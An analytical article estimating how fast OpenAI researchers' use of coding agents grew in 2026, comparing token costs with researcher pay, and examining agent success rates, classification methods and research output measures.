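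The serving cost also leaves out the cost of developing the model. In the first quarter, OpenAI's gross margin of 39% left it about $2.2 billion from $5.7 billion of revenue, and it made an operating loss of $9.3 billion after paying for research, staff and other expenses. Researchers' use of a finished model doesn't add to what it cost to train. But a company that wanted to copy OpenAI's way of working, including early access to its own models, would have to pay for the training too.

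The July break-ins added further costs. OpenAI had to investigate what its agents had done, strengthen its research systems, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. Teams lost time rebuilding their workflows, and some training stopped for two weeks. OpenAI's September post describes much of this work but gives no cost for any of it.

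## How fast has the usage grown?

The median researcher at OpenAI used about $14 of tokens a day in late March 2026 and $2,400 in October, both at list price. That is a 171-fold rise in under seven months, or a doubling about every four weeks. The rise was uneven, and part of it came from a higher price per token.

### The figures month by month

OpenAI's September post gives dollar amounts only for mid-August. The earlier amounts are approximate because they are read from its chart. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that October's median was 62% higher than September's, and its 90th percentile 105% higher. Dividing the October figures by 1.62 and 2.05 gives the September amounts.

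| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| First week of January | $0 | |
| Late March | $14 | |
| April | about $50 | |
| June | about $150 | |
| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median hardly moved between June and July, then nearly quadrupled by mid-August.

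A doubling time makes periods of different lengths comparable. It is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(later amount ÷ earlier amount)

Between mid-August and mid-October, the median rose from $600 to $2,400, doubling every month. The 90th percentile rose from $7,000 to $23,000, a factor of 3.29. That is 1.72 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 3.29) in two months, or one about every 1.2 months.

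Shorter periods give very different answers. The table below treats each monthly figure as if it described the middle of the month.

| Period | Median: growth | Median: doubling time | 90th percentile: growth | 90th percentile: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March to July | 11.6× | 31 days | | |
| July to August | 3.7× | 16 days | | |
| August to September | 2.5× | 24 days | 1.6× | 46 days |
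| September to October | 1.6× | 43 days | 2.05× | 29 days |

The September-to-October growth figures are the most reliable because OpenAI reported them as a like-for-like change. They suggest that the median researcher's usage was growing more slowly by October, while the heavy user's was growing faster. One month of data is too little to show that either change will last.

The 90th-percentile user used about 12 times as much as the median user in August, about 7.6 times as much in September and about 10 times as much in October. Typical researchers gained on heavy users in September, but heavy users pulled away again in October. The difference in dollars more than tripled between August and October, from $6,400 a day to $20,600.

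### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, made its own estimate from OpenAI's data. Emberson puts the recent doubling time at roughly a month, "according to breakpoint fits".

A breakpoint fit estimates when growth changed pace. On a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and faster growth is a steeper line. If the pace changed partway through, one line fits badly, so a breakpoint fit uses two lines that meet at a certain date. A computer adjusts the date and the slopes until the lines are as close as possible to the data. The slope of the second line gives the recent doubling time.

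The second line may cover only a few weeks of data, so moving the break can change the estimated doubling time a lot. For OpenAI's median, a line from late March to mid-August gives a doubling time of 26 days, while a line that starts in July gives 16 days. The data therefore don't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly every month".

The estimate has held up well so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, the analysis by Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson first appeared on 5 October, six weeks before OpenAI published its October figures. Anyone who had doubled $600 twice, for the two months after mid-August, would have predicted $2,400 exactly. (The analysis was then titled "Coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers is doubling roughly every month". The current title has "use" instead of "spending", which is more accurate for a list-price value.)

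The exact match is partly luck, because OpenAI's October figures cover Codex, ChatGPT Work and its personal agents, Dots, while the August figures left out some tools. If a tenth of October's median came from tools not counted in August, the doubling time would be 33 days instead of 30. If a third did, it would be 43 days. Wider counting may therefore have exaggerated the growth, but its effect would have to be very large to explain most of the increase.

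### More tokens, or more expensive ones?

Dollar values rise when people use more tokens or switch to a more expensive model. Output token counts don't include price.

OpenAI has published such counts as multiples of their November 2025 level. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher's monthly output across Codex and ChatGPT had grown more than 50-fold by June 2026. OpenAI gave the multiple as 56 in its June summary of the paper, and by August it had risen to 124.

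Output doubled about every 37 days from November to June. From June to August it grew 2.2-fold, or doubled about every 53 days. Growth in tokens slowed over the summer, while growth in dollars sped up.

The dollar value of median usage roughly quadrupled between June and mid-August, from $150 to $600. If the number of output tokens grew 2.2-fold, the value per output token must have grown about 1.8-fold. This suggests that the increase in tokens accounts for only a little over half of the rise, measured in doublings. The split is rough because the token counts are for whole months, while the $600 is for mid-August.

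A more expensive model could explain the rest. Willison guesses that the jump came when researchers got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The timing fits, as researchers were already working with Astra-class models in July. Astra's eventual list price was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so moving all of July's usage from Sol to Astra would have raised the median from $162 to $405 even if token use had stayed the same.

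This explanation has two problems. Astra was not on the public price list in late August, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it valued tokens from unreleased models. OpenAI also restricted Astra to higher-security environments on 7 August, about a week before the $600 figure. Researchers may have kept using it in those environments, or other models may account for more of the jump than Willison supposes.

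The value per output token can also rise without a change of model if researchers use fast mode more often or their agents read more input for each token they write.

Growth over the following two months was split similarly between running time and hourly price. Agents ran about 1.8 times as long in October as in August, and the minimum list price of an hour of their work rose about 1.9-fold, from $38 to $71.

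EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said the October increase may have come from more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in model behavior and agent harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that runs its commands and controls what text it receives. If a new version starts more subagents or rereads more files, usage goes up even when the researcher asks for the same thing. OpenAI hasn't published how much each cause contributed.

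### Why researchers' use grew

Some of the early growth came from people using agents for the first time, which can move a median abruptly. If six of ten researchers use no agents and the other four each use $500 of tokens a day, the median is $0. If two more start using $500 a day, the median jumps to $500, although the group's total rises by only half.

OpenAI's staff were also moving from chatbots to agents. OpenAI reports that its average worker used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August 2025. By June 2026 the switch was almost complete, so later growth had to come from people who already used agents.

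Better models increased usage in every department, but most in research. Between November and June, the median person's output rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. Part of the difference is probably that engineers had adopted Codex earlier, so their usage started from a higher level.

Researchers also hand over more kinds of work. In January their agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, according to OpenAI, every category of research activity had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. An agent monitoring a training run can work all night unattended, and longer tasks use disproportionately many tokens. Agents also succeeded more often over the same months, which made delegating more worthwhile.

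Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research by David Roodman and Emberson showing that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from AI has fallen about 47% per quarter over the past three years. At that pace, work worth $600 in mid-August would have cost about $390 by mid-October. The median researcher's usage instead quadrupled in value, so OpenAI's researchers evidently used the improvement to get better models and do more work rather than to save money.

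Organizations that pay for their tokens had slower growth. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by American businesses rose only 1.65% from September to October in data from Ramp, which manages corporate expenses. Token volume at OpenRouter rose 37% in the same month, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The OpenAI median rose 62%. These are different measures of different groups, and the Ramp and OpenRouter figures are totals rather than medians. Still, one would expect this contrast if people use more tokens when they don't pay for them.

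### Why the trend can't continue for long

If the median kept doubling every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, and the median researcher would use $9.8 million of tokens a day by October 2027, or $3.6 billion a year. If the 90th percentile grew at the same rate, every 1,000 researchers would use at least $13.4 billion a day, or $4.9 trillion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $40 billion, according to a chart in Stewart's newsletter. The annualized usage of those 1,000 researchers would pass that by about March 2027.

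The number of agents would also be absurd. At October's minimum value of $71 per hour, $13.4 billion a day would pay for about 7.8 million agents running nonstop. Stewart cites an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once, so a thousand people at one company would need 5% to 26% of that capacity.

The slower rate, 62% a month, leads to the same problem later. The median researcher would be using $784,000 of tokens a day by October 2027, or $286 million a year.

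OpenAI's computing power isn't growing nearly fast enough to support either rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the company's spending on computing triples every year, which means it doubles every seven and a half months. Researchers' usage can grow faster than that for a while if OpenAI takes chips from other work or makes tokens cheaper to serve. Higher list prices can also raise the dollar figures without any extra chips. But an agent can't run more than 24 hours a day, and once everyone has moved to the most expensive model, higher prices can't add more growth until a more expensive one is released.

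The trend is more useful over a month or two. If usage doubles every month, the median researcher would pass $7,000 a day, the heavy user's figure from August, around the start of December 2026. If it grows 62% a month, that would happen about three weeks later.

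## How does the token bill compare with a researcher's pay?

At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher uses tokens worth $600,000 at list price in a working year. If that researcher costs the company $1 million a year, the tokens come to 60% of that. For the 90th-percentile user, they come to nearly six times as much. In August, the figures were 15% and 175%.

### Turning a day into a year

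A year has about 250 working days once weekends and holidays are gone. Agents can run on all 365.

| | Per day | Over 250 days | Over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median user, August | $600 | $150,000 | $219,000 |
| Median user, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $876,000 |
| 90th-percentile user, August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $2.56 million |
| 90th-percentile user, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million | $8.40 million |

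OpenAI's September post doesn't specify whether "per day" means a working day or an average over the whole week, so annual figures for the same August user can differ by 46%. The comparisons below assume 250 working days a year, which gives the lower figures and matches how people usually work out a day's pay.

Both columns assume that usage stays the same all year, which it didn't. A researcher at the median every month would have used roughly $100,000 of tokens from January to October 2026, nearly four fifths of it in September and October. That total adds up the approximate monthly medians, with 21 working days a month and almost nothing before March. October's rate alone works out to $600,000 a year.

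The heavy user's annual figure may also not describe any one person, because the 90th-percentile user may be someone different each day. Suppose ten researchers take turns running a huge job, each using $7,000 of tokens one day in ten and none on the other days. Someone uses $7,000 every day, but each researcher uses only $175,000 a year. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it ranked people by single days or by their average over a longer period. If it used single days, perhaps few or no researchers use tokens at a rate of $1.75 million a year.

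### Salary, total pay and full cost

"Pay" can mean at least three amounts. Base salary is the fixed cash wage. Total pay adds bonuses and stock, which at an AI company can be worth more than the salary. The full cost to the employer also includes payroll taxes, insurance, equipment and office space.

The table shows a year of tokens at list price as a percentage of a hypothetical researcher's base salary ($350,000), total pay ($900,000) and full cost ($1 million). These are round numbers for the arithmetic, not OpenAI's pay scale.

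| | Base salary, $350,000 | Total pay, $900,000 | Full cost, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median user, August | 43% | 17% | 15% |
| Median user, October | 171% | 67% | 60% |
| 90th-percentile user, August | 500% | 194% | 175% |
| 90th-percentile user, October | 1,643% | 639% | 575% |

The choice of pay measure changes the result only for the October median. That researcher's tokens are worth far more than their salary but much less than their total pay. The August median is below all three pay amounts, and the heavy user's bill is above all three in both months.

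August's median token usage works out to $150,000 a year, so it exceeds the full cost only of researchers who cost less than that. August's heavy usage works out to $1.75 million a year, which is more than the full cost of any researcher below that figure.

Neither side of the comparison is a plain cash amount. A company that pays in stock doesn't hand over money when it grants the shares, but it gives away part of its ownership, and the shares may later be worth much more or much less. The tokens are valued at a retail price that OpenAI doesn't pay. The fairest comparison for OpenAI's own budget is between the full cost of the person and the serving cost of the tokens, which is probably around 40% of list price. On that basis, a year of tokens costs this much:

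- $60,000 for the August median
- $240,000 for the October median
- $700,000 for the August heavy user
- $2.3 million for the October heavy user

Only the last amount is more than the hypothetical researcher's full cost. The August heavy user's tokens are worth five times the researcher's base salary at list price, but OpenAI spends less to serve them than it would spend to employ the researcher.

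OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly, so the median user could be someone who maintains the software for experiments or manages projects. Reports of enormous pay packages in AI tend to be about a few famous scientists. Comparing the median user's $600 a day in tokens with a famous scientist's pay would make the tokens look cheaper than they are.

### Tokens and payroll for the whole organization

OpenAI's November post has a section on agent usage relative to human labor costs. The company counts this ratio among the inputs to research, along with how researchers spend their time, and separately from outputs such as code and experiments. That classification is right, because a rising ratio shows only that OpenAI is using more agent time, or more expensive agent time, for each dollar it spends on people.

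For the organization as a whole, pay should be compared with mean token use per researcher. That mean was at least $940 a day in August, or $235,000 over 250 days, and at least $3,260 a day in October, or $815,000 over 250 days. So if OpenAI's research staff cost the company less than $815,000 a year each on average, the list price of their tokens in October was higher than the cost of their labor.

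The true mean is probably well above the October floor, which assumes that everyone between the median and the 90th percentile used exactly $2,400 a day, the least they could have used. If they averaged $5,000 instead, the mean would be at least $4,300 a day, or $1.08 million a year. So by October, OpenAI's researchers were quite likely using tokens worth more at list price than the cost of employing them, even if that cost averaged $1 million a year per person. At serving cost, the same usage would come to about $430,000 a year per researcher, so employing them would still be the larger expense.

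Any such comparison goes out of date within weeks. Emberson found that usage was doubling roughly every month, while most people's pay changes about once a year. At that doubling rate, the median researcher's usage would have reached $4,000 a day, equal to a full employment cost of $1 million a year, in early November, or in mid-November at the slower growth rate of 62% a month.

### Other comparisons with pay

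People outside OpenAI made this comparison months earlier. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" on his team. Catanzaro runs applied deep learning, so that cost could include training and testing models as well as running agents. OpenAI's $7,000 figure excludes such experiments.

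Catanzaro compared the cost of the team's computing with the pay of the people already on it. Landymore presents the remark as a sign that AI agents can cost more than human workers, but testing that would require knowing what it would cost to hire enough people to do the agents' work. That could be more or less than the token bill.

Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, told the New York Times that he probably spends more than his salary on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Pay varies a great deal between cities and jobs, while tokens on a public price list cost about the same everywhere, so a bill that exceeds an engineer's salary in one country might be a third of a colleague's pay in another.

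Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed in March 2026 that companies give software engineers tokens worth roughly half their base salary, partly to recruit them. The invented researcher would get $175,000 a year, or $700 for each working day. That is $100 more than the median OpenAI researcher used per day in August. By October, the median researcher was using more than three times the allowance. Huang has an interest in the idea, since Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens.

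A token allowance like this is closer to a laboratory's equipment budget than to ordinary pay, because an engineer can't spend work tokens on personal expenses. A good allowance can still attract people, as scientists often care about the equipment they will get to use.

### How much better must the work be?

Whether the tokens are worth buying depends on how much they add to the researcher's work. The break-even point is easy to calculate:

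required increase = cost of the day's tokens ÷ value of the day's work without agents

A researcher who is paid $1 million a year and works 250 days costs $4,000 a day. Suppose a day of their work without agents is worth the same amount. Then $600 of tokens pay for themselves if they make the day's work 15% more valuable. For $7,000 of tokens to pay for themselves, the work has to become 175% more valuable, so the researcher and their agents must together produce $11,000 of value in a day.

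Changing either assumption changes the result a lot. The next table uses the list price and a serving cost of 40%, and adds a researcher whose work is worth three times what they cost.

| | Work worth $4,000, list price | Work worth $4,000, serving cost | Work worth $12,000, list price | Work worth $12,000, serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median user, August | 15% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Median user, October | 60% | 24% | 20% | 8% |
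| 90th-percentile user, August | 175% | 70% | 58% | 23% |
| 90th-percentile user, October | 575% | 230% | 192% | 77% |

A company generally hires people because it expects their work to be worth more than they cost, so the first two columns are probably too strict for a successful researcher. It is hard to guess how much more the work is worth, because most research ideas fail, but one that works may improve a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The list-price columns apply when the agents use chips that would otherwise serve paying customers.

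The August median looks easy to justify in every column. If a researcher costs $4,000 for an eight-hour day, or $500 an hour, $600 buys 72 minutes of their time. Agents that save the researcher 72 minutes a day by fixing bugs and setting up experiments cover their cost, even at list price.

The heavy user can't break even on saved time alone, because $7,000 buys 14 hours at the same rate and the researcher has only eight to save. To make up the difference, the agents must do work the researcher would never have got to, which is often less valuable than what the researcher would have chosen to do first. The researcher may learn little from a tenth variation of an experiment, for example. But they may also have good ideas that have waited months because nobody had time to write the code.

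The time spent on supervision also has to be subtracted from the increase. If agents produce $1,600 of extra work but the researcher loses two hours checking it, the net gain is $600, which only just covers the median August usage. Experiments that the agents start add computing costs that the token figure leaves out, so the gain needed to break even is higher still.

Passing the break-even point doesn't show that a researcher is using the right number of tokens. If the first $1,000 of tokens in a day adds $5,000 of value and the next $6,000 adds only $3,000, the full $7,000 produces a gain of $1,000. Stopping after the first $1,000 would have produced a gain of $4,000. At list price, the extra $6,000 of tokens loses $3,000, even though the day as a whole makes a profit. If the extra tokens cost only $2,400 to serve, they would be worth using.

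### The price of an agent's day

Agents can also be compared with people by running time. In August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and mean token use was at least $940 per researcher per day. If each researcher worked about one human workday a day, an agent-workday cost at least $303 at list prices ($940 ÷ 3.1). By October, that had risen to at least $572 ($3,260 ÷ 5.7).

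| | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workday, minimum list price | $303 | $572 |
| The same at a serving cost of 40% | $121 | $229 |
| List price as a share of a $4,000 human day | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| Researcher's time that costs as much | 36 minutes | 69 minutes |

A person who costs $303 a day costs about $76,000 over 250 days. But an agent can also run at night and on weekends, and running one continuously for a year would cost at least $332,000 at August's rate and $626,000 at October's.

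eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio of 3.1 counts the agents' running time, not how much human work they could replace, so it doesn't show that OpenAI can get a day of research for $303. If each agent-workday equaled a researcher's day, the hypothetical researcher's agents would do $12,400 of work a day for as little as $940, and OpenAI would have little reason to pay a person $4,000 a day for the same kind of work.

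An agent can get more or less done in an hour than a person can. It can write a program in a few minutes that would take a researcher all morning, but it can also spend the whole night on a mistake that a researcher would have noticed at once. OpenAI's September post doesn't specify whether running time includes the time an agent spends waiting for a test to finish.

The last row of the table is a better guide to what the agents must achieve. In August, an agent had to do at least 36 minutes' worth of a researcher's work in eight hours to justify its list price. If only one agent-workday in three produced anything useful, each useful one had to be worth at least 108 minutes of a researcher's work. That still seems a modest requirement for an agent with a clear task, but the prices are minimums, so the true requirement may be higher.

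### What researchers would give up for agents

OpenAI's researchers don't pay for tokens, so their usage doesn't show how much they value them. OpenAI surveyed 101 people about this, and the median answer was that having frontier agents for three months would be worth losing 40% of the team's staff, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The equivalent answer for computing power was 30%.

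Taken literally, the first answer means that a team of six with agents would be at least as good as a team of ten without them. If the two teams produce the same amount of work, each person with agents produces 67% more. For the researcher whose work is worth $4,000 a day, that increase is worth $2,667 a day, slightly more than the median October usage of $2,400 at list price. It doesn't cover the mean, which was at least $3,260, unless the tokens are priced at what they cost to serve.

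This calculation assumes that a team's output falls in proportion to its size. But a team of ten that loses four people might drop its least promising projects and lose only 20% of its useful output. Agents would then have to raise output from 80% to 100% of its original level, an increase of 25%. Respondents may have been thinking of either situation, so the same 40% could reflect very different views of how much agents help.

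The lower figure for computing power suggests that the median respondent would find losing chips harder than losing colleagues. That makes some sense, because AI researchers need chips to test almost any idea, and agents can do some of a colleague's coding but can't replace the chips.

A hypothetical question is a good way to find out whether people consider something essential or just convenient. Someone who thought of agents as a slightly better autocomplete wouldn't give up 40% of their team for them. The answer is a less reliable guide to how much agents are worth, because nobody has to act on it. A manager who really had to cut four of ten people might find that one of them was the only person who understood the data.

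The three-month limit also matters because a team can postpone training new people, long-term projects and careful documentation for three months without much visible harm, but not for three years. People who have rebuilt their working habits around agents would be unusually slow in the first months without them. The survey may therefore measure the disruption from taking agents away, which could be much greater than the benefit OpenAI got from introducing them.

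OpenAI could get better evidence by giving some teams a budget to divide between tokens, chips and new hires. A team that could trade $600,000 of tokens a year for another researcher would have to decide which it wanted more.

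## What does OpenAI get for the tokens?

OpenAI's researchers each produce about seven times as much code as the average before 2026. Their agents finish, without help, nearly half of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents therefore seem to do useful work, but neither figure measures how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures like these.

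### Inputs and results

An agent uses tokens while it runs, and some of its running time produces code. Researchers use some of that code to run experiments. Some experiments lead to a finding, and a few findings go into a better model. OpenAI can use more tokens, produce more code and run more experiments without getting a better model, for example if agents work all night on an experiment nobody needed.

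Token value and running time are therefore inputs to research, as Popular AI pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026).

Code is harder to classify. OpenAI's November post lists lines of code changed under "Outputs", along with experiments and a capability index called OpenAI ECI. Code is an output of programming, but a research lab writes most of its code to test ideas, so it is an input to the research. The research loses nothing if a researcher can run the same experiment with 100 lines of code instead of 1,000.

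### Code, experiments and requests for help

The sevenfold rise in code is close to the eightfold rise per contributor that Grendel1209 (2026) reads in the November data from OpenAI's charts. But Grendel1209, writing in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, doubts that lines of code track productivity.

There are good reasons for that doubt. An agent that writes 1,000 lines and later replaces them all has changed at least 2,000 lines, but the project has grown by only 1,000. Agents also make it easy to write code that people would once have done without, such as a program run once to draw a chart. Such a program may be useful, but it is probably worth less per line than code a researcher would have spent a morning writing by hand.

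Experiments are closer to research results. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as Codex use grew, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly over the period. More computing power allows more experiments even without agents, so this high doesn't show how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

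A count of experiments also doesn't measure their size. A team that splits one large training run into ten small ones runs ten times as many experiments on the same chips. August was an unusual month because OpenAI had just restricted work on its Astra model, and researchers moved some of their computing to other models. If they replaced a few big Astra runs with many smaller ones, the restriction would have contributed to the record.

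The average also depends on who counts as an active experimenter. If ten people run ten experiments each, and agents then let five colleagues run two each, the total rises from 100 to 110 but the average falls from 10 to 7.3. The average would then understate what the agents had added.

By the November post, according to Grendel1209, experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off while token use kept rising fast. The value of the median researcher's token use quadrupled between August and October, so each experiment seems to have taken far more tokens than before. Researchers may have run out of chips for more experiments. Agents may also have used the extra tokens to plan experiments more carefully or to do unrelated work, or they may have wasted more tokens.

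Researchers also ask each other for less help. They now start fewer posts in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support, a count that excludes replies. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone. Attendance also fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has dropped its sessions to work on other improvements.

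The decline in posted questions is the most convincing of the activity measures, though the least dramatic. A researcher with a broken experiment still needs an answer, and OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with its research systems. Nobody has much reason to post fewer questions just to make agents look good. The decline also saves time for the people who used to answer. But it doesn't show whether the agents' answers are as good as a colleague's, and a researcher who accepts a bad fix may not find out for weeks.

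### How OpenAI decides whether an agent succeeded

OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier" to measure how often coding agents do what researchers ask. It sorts tasks into successes, failures and uncertain cases, and can look up information before classifying a task. The September results cover only tasks for which OpenAI could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of what actually happened. If a researcher asked an agent to repair a program, for example, that evidence might be a later run in which the program worked.

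OpenAI then groups the tasks by how long a person would need for them, as a stand-in for difficulty. These times are estimates, since nobody repeats each task by hand. Johnston and colleagues had language models make similar estimates for their June study of Codex. If the estimates run high, a "three-hour" task might take a person 90 minutes, and the success rates would be for easier work than they appear to be. An error that stayed the same from month to month would affect the trend less.

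In November OpenAI published these rates of success without human intervention, as EconoTimes reports:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still do worse on longer tasks, but the gap has narrowed in relative terms. Their success rate on the longer tasks was 57% of their rate on the shorter ones in March and 76% in October. If each further doubling of task length cut success by the same proportion as in October, agents would finish about 27% of 8–16 hour tasks and 20% of 16–32 hour tasks on their own. This extrapolates from only two points, but it gives an idea of how often an agent might complete "a few days" of work, the phrase in OpenAI's definition of a research intern.

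The September charts leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier marked as uncertain, which is a serious weakness. If 30 out of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 are uncertain, the chart would show a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The Rundown AI also warns that this exclusion limits how broadly the results apply. Tasks with unclear outcomes may well be the more open-ended ones, where agents probably do worse.

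OpenAI also removed points on its September trend chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. That reduces the noise, but a rate of 50% from 50 sessions still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Success with and without help

In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. A one-line correction and an hour of rewriting would both count as an intervention.

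The November rates exclude these assisted successes, so they understate how often a researcher ends up with a finished task. In October, agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. If half of all successes on those tasks had needed help, the total success rate would have been 70%. The real total is uncertain because OpenAI updated its method between the two posts, and agents may have needed help less often by October.

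The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, misses this distinction. It says agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but the underlying figure is that agents succeeded 25% of the time without human intervention. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

A modest rise in unaided success can make delegating much more attractive, because the researcher has to check the work whether or not it succeeds. The time saved is roughly:

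time saved = success rate × time the task would take a person − time spent checking

Suppose a three-hour task takes 30 minutes to check, a six-hour task takes an hour, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. At OpenAI's success rates, the average result per task would be:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour task | 11 minutes saved | 53 minutes saved |
| Six-hour task | 13 minutes lost | 66 minutes saved |

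The success rate on the three-hour task only doubled, but the time saved grew almost fivefold. Delegating the six-hour task lost time at first, but later saved more time than delegating the three-hour one. The checking times are invented, and real researchers can rescue some failed attempts, but the example helps explain how token use could grow so much faster than success rates.

### Better agents or easier tasks?

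OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise in success doesn't measure the improvement in the agents alone. In principle, the change in tasks could account for the whole rise.

Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 15% of coding tasks, and these rates never change. Suppose also that each task would take a person two to four hours.

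| Out of 100 tasks | Monitoring | Coding | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12 | 88 | 23 |
| October | 48 | 52 | 46 |

The overall success rate doubles because researchers give the agents more monitoring work, even though the agents have not improved at any task. The split is hypothetical, but monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August, so the effect is a real concern.

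OpenAI finds that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level tasks and longer ones. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the rise in success would instead understate how much the agents improved.

OpenAI could correct for much of this by weighting October's success rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of tasks in March. In the example, this gives a corrected October rate of 12% × 80% + 88% × 15%, or about 23%, the same as in March. The correction works only if the categories are narrow enough, since "coding" can cover both fixing a typo and building a new training system.

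Better agents probably explain a good part of the real rise. OpenAI released several stronger models between March and October, and success on the longer tasks nearly tripled. A change in the choice of tasks would have to be very large to produce that alone.

OpenAI's researchers can get more finished work by using better agents or by learning which jobs to give them. Either one raises current output, but the difference matters for predictions, because output stops rising from better task choice once researchers know what agents can do.

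### What agents do in each phase of research

To see what the tokens go toward, OpenAI sorted them using a classification of AI research work developed by Epoch AI. It follows the approach of O*NET, a long-standing American system for describing occupations, and divides the work into six phases:

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, and where to put resources |
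| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

The code that dominated the agents' work in January belongs to the Build phase. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of the tokens that agents write, even after months of growth in every category.

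Token counts are a poor guide to how important each phase is. A decision to cancel a training run might take one sentence and free thousands of chips, while an agent that watches the run overnight can fill pages with routine notes. So agents could influence planning more than their token count suggests. OpenAI writes that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is better evidence than token counts that agents have little influence on planning.

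Agents also do much better at some work than others. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving.

The difference makes sense. An agent that monitors a run reads logs and measurements, looks for known signs of trouble and reports what it finds. It can do this for hours. Code for running models has to be both correct and fast on many chips, and a small mistake can slow every request. Some problems appear only under heavy use, so code that passes an agent's tests may still not be good enough.

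The 79% figure may also overstate how well the agents perform. If most training runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports "no problem" will usually be right. A better measure would count the real problems the agents caught and the false alarms they raised. Missing one fault that ruins a week of training could cost more than dozens of correct reports save.

Better inference code would lower OpenAI's cost of serving every token, including the ones its researchers use, but inference code is one of the areas where agents most often need a person's help.

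OpenAI separately tracks, in workweeks, how much its people contribute to each research area. Contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January through September, the largest absolute increase of any area. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The rise therefore reflects a change in where people put their effort and can't be credited to the agents. The tally is only a proxy for effort, because it doesn't count all the time people worked.

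### Who has the ideas?

For its November post, OpenAI also interviewed researchers about working with agents. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers complained about "AI slop" (poor work that AI produces in bulk) and criticized the agents' research judgment.

Research judgment includes knowing which experiments are worth running and when a surprising result is probably a bug. Poor judgment does more harm when an agent can write code quickly, because the agent can build a series of experiments on a bad assumption before anyone checks it. A researcher then has to read through the results to find out that they are worthless. Low-quality output like this slows the research, but it also adds code and uses tokens, which makes the usage figures look better.

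Interviewees credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

If that is right, agents had begun to contribute to the Design phase as well as the work that follows it. A pretraining insight can be very valuable because it may improve everything a model does. But "helped to generate" could mean that an agent proposed the idea, or that it ran the analysis in which a researcher noticed something. People are also bad at remembering where an idea came from after a long exchange with a colleague, and the same is probably true with an agent.

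The interviewees work for OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its agents are useful, so their complaints are more credible. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage over agents in coming up with ideas would last. That is a guess, but the researcher sees the agents' ideas every day and would presumably prefer to keep the advantage.

### Why research speeds up less than coding does

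In the September post, OpenAI warns that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics" because research has many possible bottlenecks. Researchers have to think of an improvement, write tests for it, build the systems to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and combine the change with everything else in the final model. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. As agents take over some of the work, researchers spend more of their time on the parts that are hardest to automate.

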